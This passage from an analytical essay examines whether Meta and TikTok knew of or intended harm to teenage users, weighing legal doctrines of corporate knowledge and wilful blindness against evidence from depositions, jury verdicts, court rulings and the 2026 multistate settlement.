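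This is the collective knowledge doctrine. Critics have pointed out that the court also relied on evidence about individual employees and about the bank's indifference to its duties, so it may not have needed to add up what different employees knew. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove knowledge this way under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly making false claims for government money. The doctrine also faces a philosophical objection. If one employee knows that a valve is stuck and another knows that a stuck valve will burst the pipe, but they haven't talked to each other, it doesn't follow that anyone expects the pipe to burst.

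TikTok's live-streaming service, TikTok Live, is a useful test because many employees knew part of the problem. NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms*, published in October 2026, draws on depositions of TikTok staff that plaintiffs filed in federal court that March. The main witness is Reagen Maher, who held senior safety and investigations roles from 2021 to 2024. An internal investigation found 112,000 streams in January 2022 in which children aged 13 to 15 appeared, although the minimum age for hosting was then 16, and identified a risk that adults were grooming them.

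Other employees knew how the children got access and why their streams spread. Takvim's *TikTok’ta çocuk güvenliği skandalı! Eski yönetici aylarca süren sonuçsuz uyarıları anlattı*, a Turkish report with more details from the depositions, describes a loophole that gave adult features to anyone who signed up through Google or Meta. A separate internal review found that 54.3% of the hosts aged 13 to 15 had signed up through another platform. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025) quotes staff writing that the recommendation algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts", the virtual presents that viewers buy for hosts, and that this "incentivizes sexual content".

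Together, these facts imply that TikTok's system was promoting sexualised streams, some of them by children, and that TikTok was taking a share of the money. On the collective account, TikTok knew this even if nobody there had connected the facts. But someone had made much of the connection. Maher led the investigation, known as Project Meramec, and Utah quotes an internal finding that "transactional sexual content" did well on most of the business's measures of success and that TikTok pushed it to a list of top streams. So the doctrine isn't needed to show that someone at TikTok understood the problem, but it is harder to establish who else did.

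According to NPR, Maher testified that her findings had reached V Pappas, then TikTok's chief operating officer. Takvim reports more fully that she sent her report to Eric Han, the head of trust and safety, and believed he had taken it to Pappas. Unless there is other evidence, the claim that the findings reached Pappas rests on Maher's belief about what Han did. The questioning also covered messages about informing Chew, the chief executive, and Adam Wang, who ran TikTok Live.

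Maher's messages suggest that the warning reached people but didn't persuade them. She told a colleague that "senior leaders know about this issue" and that some projects to fix parts of it were under way. She also wrote that she had been fighting for months "with people who didn't think the harms are severe enough". If those people had heard that adults were paying 14-year-olds to undress, they knew about the harm and judged it not severe enough to act on. But the published extracts don't identify them or show exactly what she had told them.

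The figure of 112,000 counts streams, not children, as Maher clarified under oath, and many of the streams had the same host. Utah's lawyers nonetheless call the streams "users", and the Standard-Examiner, a Utah newspaper, reported them as children. The investigation also found that viewers sent about a million gifts in January 2022 to streams that TikTok shut down for breaking its rules, but that total includes streams by adults.

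The date of the finding also matters. Utah presents Project Meramec as TikTok's response to the Forbes article of April 2022, but Maher testified that her team had identified the grooming risk before the article appeared. If she is right, TikTok had the finding before any outside pressure. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection, TikTok shared the results at an internal "Safety Summit" in May 2022. That month, while considering raising the minimum age to 18, it also counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, who had spent more than seven million minutes streaming. The state treats this as putting a price on children's safety. The count does show that people with the finding were considering a specific remedy, but it is not sinister in itself, since any company would want to know how many users a change would affect.

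No jury has yet heard these depositions. TikTok's spokesperson told NPR that the claims were "clearly cherry-picked at the behest of trial lawyers". In Engadget's *Employees warned TikTok about child exploitation, court documents show*, the company says it has spent billions of dollars on trust and safety and introduced more than 50 preset protections for teenagers.

### The company as an agent

Some philosophers think that a company can hold views of its own. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. When executives follow these rules, their separate acts become a corporate act, done for the company's reasons, which may not be any executive's own.

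Christian List and Philip Pettit made the argument more precise in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three executives have to decide whether to redesign a feed. Company policy requires a redesign if distress among teenage users is serious and the engagement target makes it worse. They disagree:

| Executive | Is the distress serious? | Does the target make it worse? | Redesign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
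| Head of product | Yes | No | No |
| Head of finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two questions and apply the policy, the company redesigns the feed, even though two of the three think it shouldn't. If they vote directly on the redesign, the company keeps the feed as it is, even though a majority accepts each reason for changing it. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't stay consistent by following the majority on everything. It needs a procedure that sometimes overrules its members, and the resulting view is the group's own and can't be inferred from any one member's beliefs.

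On this account, we can tell whether Meta knew something by looking at what information its procedures used. The 2020 decision on private accounts is good evidence of knowledge by this test, because the people deciding considered the predicted harm as a reason and gave more weight to the growth team's forecast.

Decisions about ranking may have gone differently. If Béjar is right that Meta treated anything it didn't measure as nonexistent, a hundred employees could have known of a finding about girls' body image without it entering a launch review. After Babel's *TikTok Is Harming Children at an Industrial Scale*, an advocates' compilation of state filings, quotes a similar account from a TikTok employee, who said staff made sure that changes didn't affect "core metrics" because leaders "don't buy into problems" with compulsive use. Read literally, that helps the leaders a little, since people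 who don't believe in a problem can't know about it. Brian Boland, a former Meta vice-president whom KOAA quotes from the school districts' brief, testified that user safety was "not something they think about". He meant this as an accusation, but it describes indifference better than knowledge.

It would be odd if a company could excuse itself this way, because people design the procedures, and a company that allows only engagement figures into its launch reviews has decided in advance what it will notice. The procedural account is most useful for distinguishing findings the company considered and overruled from those it never considered. The collective account seems better suited to duties such as reporting a transaction or warning parents, where the company only has to pass on information its staff already have. To show that Meta chose its objective, critics must show that the finding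 reached the people or process that could change that objective, since adding together what its employees knew is not enough.

### Wilful blindness

Sometimes a company doesn't learn of a finding because someone prevented it. The leading American test for this comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any American patents. It didn't tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent, and the manufacturer later argued that it hadn't known about the patent either.

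The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge if the defendant believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Merely disregarding a known risk is closer to recklessness and doesn't meet this test. An executive who fails to read the research through inattention isn't wilfully blind, although she may be neglecting her duties.

TikTok's handling of its users' ages is the closest published match. In 2018, after its parent company bought Musical.ly, an app popular with teenagers, staff planned a survey to find out who its American users were. NPR reports that Wang confirmed an exchange with Alex Zhu, Musical.ly's co-founder, noting that offering "elementary school" as an answer would violate COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. The survey avoided questions that could reveal ages. According to Takvim, Wang wrote that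 if the Federal Trade Commission heard about the survey, it might ask for the results, and he wasn't sure that would be good.

The first message may have an innocent explanation. COPPA restricts what a company may collect from children under 13, so the question itself may have seemed illegal. The second message is harder to explain innocently, because Wang was worried about the regulator seeing the answers. He would have had little reason to worry unless he expected some of them to come from young children. That would satisfy both parts of the test. But the fact TikTok avoided confirming was that children under 13 were using the app, not that the app was harming them.

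The government later alleged that TikTok continued to avoid the question of users' ages. According to the FTC, TikTok classed accounts created through services such as Google as "age unknown", and these grew into the millions. As of 2020, it allegedly kept accounts that it knew belonged to children under 13 unless the child explicitly admitted their age and other rigid conditions were met. Reviewers spent five to seven seconds on each account. If the allegation is accurate, this rule for keeping accounts had more to do with avoiding having to act on knowledge than with avoiding the knowledge itself.

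Legal tests treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, but it may not always be as bad. Suppose two drivers each suspect that a parcel contains drugs. One doesn't look because he wants to be able to deny knowing, the other because the sender has threatened to hurt him if he does. Both avoid the truth deliberately, but the first is clearly worse. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only when it involves a serious enough breach of the duty to inform oneself. The wilfully ignorant person already runs a risk he is aware of, and if his failure to check is also bad enough, the two faults together can be as bad as acting with knowledge.

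So it matters a great deal why a social media company didn't investigate. If Meta didn't test how its ranking affected teenagers' mood because it couldn't get parents' consent, its ignorance is much easier to forgive than if it feared the answer. ABC17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports Béjar's charge that Meta had a culture of "see no evil, hear no evil". Sandberg and Mosseri answered his email, so they could hardly claim not to know about the survey figures. The charge fits better if they then chose not to find out what was causing the problem.

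Two former virtual reality researchers at Meta, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, made a more direct accusation in September 2025. They told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research into harm to children. In one interview in Germany, a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. Sattizahn said the company ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their written notes of what the teenager had said.

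Meta called the allegations nonsense and said that they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies connected with its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on topics including young people's safety, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies is good evidence against a blanket ban, but little evidence of which questions the lawyers turned down. The privacy argument might justify deleting the recording, but it is a less convincing reason for having no record at all, since the researchers could presumably have noted, without identifying anyone, that a family had reported such an approach. The researchers would still remember the interview without the notes, but the finding would be less likely to reach anyone who could act on it and harder for a court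 to find later.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court considered messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit parts of their work on teenagers. Legal advice is normally confidential, but she ruled that these messages fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes that protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta replied that they were routine discussions between lawyers and clients and that nobody had deleted any research. A judge can apply the exception on far less evidence than a plaintiff needs to win at trial, and another court might read the same messages differently. Some advice of this kind is sound. If a lawyer had told a researcher to limit the headline of the "one in three teen girls" slide to girls who already had body-image problems, the
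 headline would have been more accurate, but telling the researcher not to ask the question again would have been different.

The school districts' lawyers allege wilful blindness sparingly. In the table of contents of *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, they accuse Meta, TikTok and YouTube of "knowledge" of harms and only Snap of "knowledge and willful blindness". Presumably they prefer to allege knowledge because it is the more serious charge and they think they can prove it.

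### Cherry-picking and the Pinto memo

Norring (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted a few lines from the unsealed records as proof that the companies had deliberately addicted children. One, from a YouTube document, reads "Vision, we aspire to create an app that is … addictive." The words omitted before "addictive" might have qualified it. In another, a Meta employee calls child safety "an explicit non-goal". Planning documents at technology companies often list "non-goals", meaning work that a team is leaving out of a particular project, sometimes because another team is doing it. The phrase could be routine or as bad as it sounds, and only the rest of the document would show which.

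Selection matters more as the number of documents grows. If one message in 100,000 contains a tasteless joke or a wild exaggeration, ten million messages will contain about 100 of them, which is more than enough for a legal brief. A shocking quote is therefore weak evidence of how a company thinks. Selection is much less of a problem with a record of a decision, because context may explain why a company rejected private accounts, but the company still rejected them.

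TikTok has made the cherry-picking objection since at least 2024, when OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) quoted it. The company would be more persuasive if it supplied the missing context more often. In Utah it asked the court to keep large parts of 28 of the complaint's 176 paragraphs secret, and a judge ordered most of that material released. It did give the court one figure that the state had left out when citing the Project Meramec presentation.

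Jurors can test the objection one item at a time. The Indian Express's *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds* reports that Meta argued at a September 2026 privacy trial that the state had picked snippets of its public statements and ignored the qualifications around them. The jury found 26 of the 29 statements misleading.

The most famous internal document in American product liability, a Ford memo, has been badly misread. In the 1970s Ford sold a small car, the Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The memo compared the benefits of preventing 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles with the cost of modifying 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each. Valuing a life at $200,000, it put the benefits at about $49.5 million and the costs at about $137 million. Generations of students have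 learned that Ford decided to let Pinto drivers burn because of this calculation.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that almost every part of that story is wrong. Ford's staff wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, as a comment on a proposed rule. It covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, not just Pintos, and dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The $200,000 came from the regulator's figures. The engineers who designed the Pinto didn't use the memo, and the judge in the best-known Pinto trial kept it from the jury.

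Schwartz didn't conclude that Ford was blameless. The jury had other evidence that Ford knew from crash tests how vulnerable the tank was and had passed over inexpensive improvements. That evidence was less striking than the memo, but it connected what Ford's managers had learned with what they decided. The Instagram slide about one in three girls could easily become another Pinto memo, because it is widely quoted but few people can name a decision that depended on it.

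### From a finding to a decision

To connect a finding with a decision, critics would first have to show that the finding reached someone who could change the objective before that person next set or renewed it. The senators who wrote to Meta after Béjar's testimony seem to have understood this, because they asked for every reply to his email and every time anyone had forwarded it. A forwarded copy with a comment from the person who set Instagram's goals would be better evidence of that connection than another survey.

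It also has to be clear that the recipient understood the finding, and an argument about it is often the best evidence of that. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* describes a product manager's objection to a plan to give some users a version of TikTok's feed-reset tool that did nothing. The manager wrote that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with the purpose of the feature. A colleague answered that this was a common way to test products, so nobody in the exchange could later claim to have been unaware of the objection. According to the complaint, TikTok ran the tests anyway, with more than 63,000 placements in placebo groups in 2023.

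The finding must also concern the objective, and the people deciding must have had an alternative. New York alleges that in a test in early 2022, TikTok withheld a protection against repetitive distressing videos from about 10% of its American users, an estimated 15 million people. One was a 16-year-old who later died by suicide, and an internal review linked what he had seen to the company's decision to withhold the protection from him. The protection was an existing alternative, and the staff who ran the test must have known what it was for.

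Companies need comparison groups to learn whether a protection works, so the test could have been responsible, depending on what TikTok was trying to find out. New York says TikTok measured the effects on engagement, time spent and advertising revenue across these experiments. If staff also tracked distress and planned to stop early if it rose, they were investigating a harm, but if they tracked only the business figures, they were measuring how much business TikTok would lose by preventing one.

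The last requirement is a reason recorded at the time by someone involved in the decision. For private accounts, most of this evidence exists, although the lawyers haven't publicly named who made the final decision. For Instagram's ranking of teenagers' feeds, the best place to look would be the papers and attendance lists from the meetings where Meta set its time-spent goals. If the well-being research was in those papers, the executives who approved the goals would find it hard to say it had never reached them. If it wasn't, somebody could ask who decided to leave it out.

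## What have juries, courts and settlements decided about intent?

By November 2026, two juries and a judge had ruled against Meta over harm to young users, and Meta had settled with almost every state. The courts mostly considered whether Meta had been careless, had misled people or had taken a risk it knew about, so these results do not prove that the company meant to hook children. They decided much less about the ranking objective, because federal law protects companies from many claims about what their feeds show.

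### Four states of mind

American lawyers often grade fault with four terms from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, completed the code in 1962. The institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, which covers civil claims for injuries, has similar levels but draws the lines between them in different places.

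| State of mind | Model Penal Code | Restatement (Third) of Torts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object. | This counts as intent (section 1). |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain. | This also counts as intent, if the person knows that the result is substantially certain (section 1). |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. | The person knows of the risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and the precaution would be so small a burden compared with the risk that omitting it shows indifference (section 2). |
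| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. | The person does not take reasonable care (section 3). |

In tort law, someone can intend a result without wanting it. In a 1955 case from Washington State, a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The state's supreme court held that he could be liable for battery even without wanting her to fall, as long as he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

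The institute's commentary on section 1 recommends limiting the rule to cases where the person knows that the harm will happen to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one place. Without that limit, a company with a hundred million users might seem to intend every injury it can predict. In the commentary's examples, a knife manufacturer can be sure that some customers will cut themselves, and a skyscraper developer can be fairly sure that some workers will get hurt, but neither injures anyone intentionally. The rule becomes less convincing as the victims become harder to identify, the period gets longer and the chain of causes gets more complicated.

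This limit would probably protect Meta from the claim that it intended teenagers' depression. But unlike a knife manufacturer, which has no record of the people its knives injure, Meta matched unhappy teenagers with the posts they had seen, in a 2023–24 study. If someone at Meta had been nearly certain that more of the same posts would hurt a particular girl in that group, the argument that the victims were anonymous would no longer help Meta much. The complicated chain of causes would still help, since Meta's own researchers could not establish which way the causation ran.

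Recklessness fits most of the recorded decisions better, because that test compares the risk with the burden of reducing it. Hiring 24 more people to work on well-being would have been a tiny burden for Meta. The decision about private accounts is harder to judge, since the growth team expected Instagram to lose teenage users because of them. A jury would have to decide how much weight a company may give to losing users when the alternative is millions of unwanted messages.

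### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M., brought the first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, she was 6 when she first used YouTube and 9 when she first used Instagram. She testified that her childhood use of these apps went on "all day long". She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, so the jury made no finding about either.

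Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore concentrated on design, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her depression and body dysmorphia, not that the apps were the only cause.

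On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors found the companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and found that they had known of possible adverse effects on minors but failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was held responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million, which is about what it took in every 11 minutes in 2025. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous, but California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in civil cases.

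Unlike the negligence finding, the finding about warnings involves awareness of harm. But knowing that a product can harm some users is far from being practically certain that it will harm a particular user.

The punitive damages are more relevant to intent, because the jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud". Section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines malice more broadly than everyday English does. It covers intent to injure the plaintiff, and also despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Oppression is despicable conduct that puts someone through cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of that person's rights. Fraud is intentional deception or concealment that aims to injure someone or deprive them of property or legal rights.

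The jury could therefore have found malice even if the executives didn't want any teenager to be harmed, as long as they knew of a serious risk and carried on. This is close to recklessness, though "despicable" is a stricter requirement. Because the three terms are alternatives, we can't tell from the finding whether the jurors thought anyone set out to deceive.

We can still learn a good deal from the finding about who was at fault. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not". When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed or approved the misconduct, or have knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. If the jurors followed the statute, they based the finding on the conduct of at least one such person, not just on the combined knowledge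 of scattered employees.

Some reports went further than the verdict. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) says the jury concluded that the apps "were deliberately built to be addictive". Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that, and the jurors may have believed him. But they could have reached every reported finding without believing it, if they thought the companies wanted people's time and disregarded the danger that use would become compulsive.

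The companies mainly disputed the cause of Kaley's problems. They pointed to abuse at home described in her medical records, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of one minute a day. But a former therapist testified that social media and Kaley's sense of self were closely related. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design harmed Kaley regardless of content. Both companies plan to appeal, and Meta argues that the case tries to get round Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

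### New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about sexual exploitation and mental health. According to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, the jury took only a day and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations.

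The finding that Meta misled people does not establish its state of mind about the harm itself. A company could lie about a risk it was trying hard to reduce, and it could also be honest about a harm it had decided to accept. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers misleading statements "knowingly made", but the state's supreme court held in 1991 that this includes statements that the speaker would have discovered were misleading by using reasonable diligence. The act allows civil penalties only for wilful violations, so the jurors presumably thought that Meta had done more than make a careless mistake.

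The finding of unconscionable practices bears more directly on the question about objectives. A company that takes advantage of children's inexperience has to benefit from it somehow, and the obvious benefit for Meta is engagement. But the verdict, as reported, doesn't single out the ranking system.

In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he agreed with the state's claims about addictive algorithms and an environment that connected children with predators. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million to treat the harms.

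In *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) quote the judge comparing Meta to a factory whose pollution harms people beyond its walls. Meta had argued that it interfered with no public right and that teenagers in the state also used other platforms.

The factory comparison is useful because nuisance law has long dealt with owners who learn of a harm after they start. According to the commentary on section 825 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, the first invasion of smoke may be unintentional, but if the owner knows that the smoke is reaching people and keeps the furnace running, any further invasion is intentional. If this rule applied to a feed, any harm that continued after the company learned of it would be intentional, even if it began as an innocent mistake and nobody's goals had changed. But a factory owner can see the smoke drift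 over the neighbours' houses, and Meta could reply that it had no such direct knowledge. That reply would be strong for depression, where its evidence amounted to a credible warning, and weaker for unwanted contact, which it counted.

Biedscheid's order lasts five years. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* reports that Meta must limit teenagers to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, make under-18s' Instagram accounts private by default, hide their like counts and pause notifications at night and during school hours. The state also asked him to order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling and autoplay, but he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't. Meta may therefore keep the algorithms, even though he accepted that addictive algorithms were part of the nuisance. According to KANW's *New Mexico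 judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026), Meta said that it would appeal and that the claims against it misrepresent the facts.

New Mexico won a much larger sum in October, but in a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found nearly 44 million wilful violations. The maximum penalty would have been about $219.5 billion.

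That case shows how a court can infer wilfulness, though it doesn't concern teenagers' mental health. Mathew found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. That sequence is easy to prove with dated documents, without guessing what an executive wanted. Meta's lawyer objected that such a fine would be unconstitutionally excessive and that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal, which he says could take three or four years.

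### What the federal judge thought a jury could find

The fullest judicial discussion of what Meta's leaders knew is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that pretrial ruling in the federal case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on 29 June to throw out the claims of 29 states. She was deciding what a jury could reasonably find and did not rule on what had happened.

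The states accused Meta of lying about addiction. In 2018, for instance, Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. Meta argued that social media addiction is not in the standard manuals of mental disorders, so denying it could not be a knowing falsehood. It added that even if some employees thought the apps were addictive, those beliefs could not be attributed to the executives who spoke in public.

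The judge rejected both arguments. She thought people could reasonably take the denials to mean that Meta had not designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, whatever doctors call the condition. She also found evidence that Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, "may have had individualized knowledge". The evidence included two 2019 emails that gave Zuckerberg research or statistics about problematic use. One, copied to Mosseri, also mentioned "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook harmed well-being. Zuckerberg answered "Yes" in a deposition when a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

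This is probably the clearest published evidence that the person who controlled Meta's objective knew about compulsive use, but it does not address the cause. A casino owner could similarly agree that many customers have gambling problems but insist that those problems began before they came to the casino.

The order also gives some of the missing context for the "IG is a drug" message. Its writer complained that Mosseri didn't want to hear it and "freaked out when I talked about dopamine". This reads more like a serious complaint than a joke, and if it is accurate, Mosseri had at least heard the argument. In the same exhibit, an employee blames "top down directives" for pushing everything towards making people come back. Another document describes teenagers' sensitivity to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, as something that "presents opportunities for us". This is the closest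 thing in the order to evidence of purpose, because someone was treating a vulnerability as useful. But the extract doesn't show what product, if any, came of it.

Some of the same evidence helps Meta. A 2023 Instagram presentation described problematic use as a "driver of churn", because teenagers who said Instagram interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete it. If compulsive use drives teenagers away, Meta has a commercial reason to reduce it. Zuckerberg made a similar point to the Los Angeles jury when he asked why people would keep using a product they weren't enjoying. But most product tests measure what users do in the next few weeks, so a team could raise this month's figures in a way that loses Instagram users next year.

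Gonzalez Rogers concluded that the states had enough evidence of "scienter", or guilty knowledge, to meet "the highest standard set by state law". Both sides agreed that Colorado, for example, requires only that a company acted knowingly or recklessly, so her conclusion was not a finding of intent to harm. She had also narrowed the states' claims about unfair design because of Section 230. They could rely on appearance-altering features, tools for restricting time and Instagram's provision for multiple accounts, a list that did not include the ranking of posts.

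### The cases that settled

Meta settled most of the cases in which a trial might have tested this evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in May Meta settled with the Breathitt school district, whose case would have been the first by a school district to go to trial. The district had alleged that social media addiction forced schools to spend enormous resources on a mental health crisis.

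Tennessee's case got further, with a trial that opened on 27 July. The state's attorney general told the jury that Meta's research had revealed harm to teenagers but the "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. Meta began its defence with the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm, who testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. This is the argument about churn again, but the jury never reached a verdict on it. *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit* (Hall, 2026) reports that the case ended in a settlement in August.

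The four-state trial in Oakland opened in mid-August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. Béjar testified in the first week. On 26 August Meta and 52 attorneys general announced a settlement of up to $17.1 billion. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the potential total to about $18 billion. (Alabama's share was a fairly modest $117 million.)

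Only $12 billion of the multistate money is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit for teenagers, which PPC Land reports is initially two hours.

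Meta must also do the following:

- mute notifications during school hours and limit them at night
- hide like and reaction counts from teenagers by default
- bar some filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised
- sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year, to a set standard of accuracy
- give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems and internal documents.

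If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures.

### What the settlement can show

Press releases about the agreement are poor evidence of what Meta intended. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) describes claims that Meta "knowingly exposed young users to serious mental harms", and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says it alleged that the company knew of possible harm but "chose to prioritize growth and revenue". Meta denied these allegations, and the agreement is expressly not an admission of wrongdoing.

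The size of the payment doesn't show whether the company is guilty either. Suppose an innocent company thinks there is a 15% chance that juries will order it to pay $100 billion. Its expected loss is $15 billion, so paying $12 billion to end the litigation would be sensible even before legal fees and bad publicity. A guilty company that expected to lose might pay the same amount because the states wanted to avoid years of appeals. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that both sides in a settlement give up something they wanted.

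The settlement is much better evidence of what Meta can do. Within months of settling, Meta must cap teenagers' time, silence notifications and hide like counts, all of which it once refused to do or left optional. American rules of evidence make a similar distinction. A plaintiff generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, but can use it to prove that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

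Feasible limits may still be unaffordable, though, and the conditional $5 billion is some evidence of that. Meta would agree to pay more and restrict itself more if its rivals did the same, which makes sense because teenagers who are locked out of Instagram at night can open TikTok, just as the adults who left Instagram in the election study moved to other apps. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will only be effective if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. That is probably true, but it would also protect Meta's share of teenagers' attention. These terms suggest that Meta cares at least as much about its position relative to competitors as about the minutes teenagers spend on Instagram.

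Critics disagree about whether the settlement does too little or too much. Torrez of New Mexico complains in Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026) that it omits protections the state won at trial. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomes the limits on time and notifications but says the settlement addresses features and "not the engine". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, notes that endless scrolling remains.

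The complaint about the engine is largely right. None of the terms described above stops Meta from ranking teenagers' posts by predicted engagement, although California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises "fundamental changes". The option of a chronological feed comes closest, but it will help only those who switch it on, and fewer than 1% of users switched on Take a Break, hidden likes or Quiet Mode when those were optional. The time cap does more. Meta can still compete for a teenager's first two hours each day, but after that it can't gain any more of their time that day, however engaging the feed is.

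The digital-rights group EFF (2026) thinks the agreement is bad for all internet users and worse for teenagers. To find the teenagers, Meta must estimate everyone's age, including that of adults who might have good reasons for staying anonymous. Teenagers mostly can't loosen the restrictions without their parents, who receive a lot of information about their children's online lives. This could be dangerous for, say, a gay 16-year-old who has found friends on Instagram and whose parents are hostile. Most of the remedies that depend on age reduce privacy, and better evidence about what Meta intended wouldn't change that.

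### The comparison with tobacco

Commentators have called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. The closest legal precedent is *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006). After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the main American cigarette companies had run a fraudulent scheme for decades. They had publicly denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, while acknowledging both in their own documents. She also found that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, marketed to young people while denying it, and suppressed research. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

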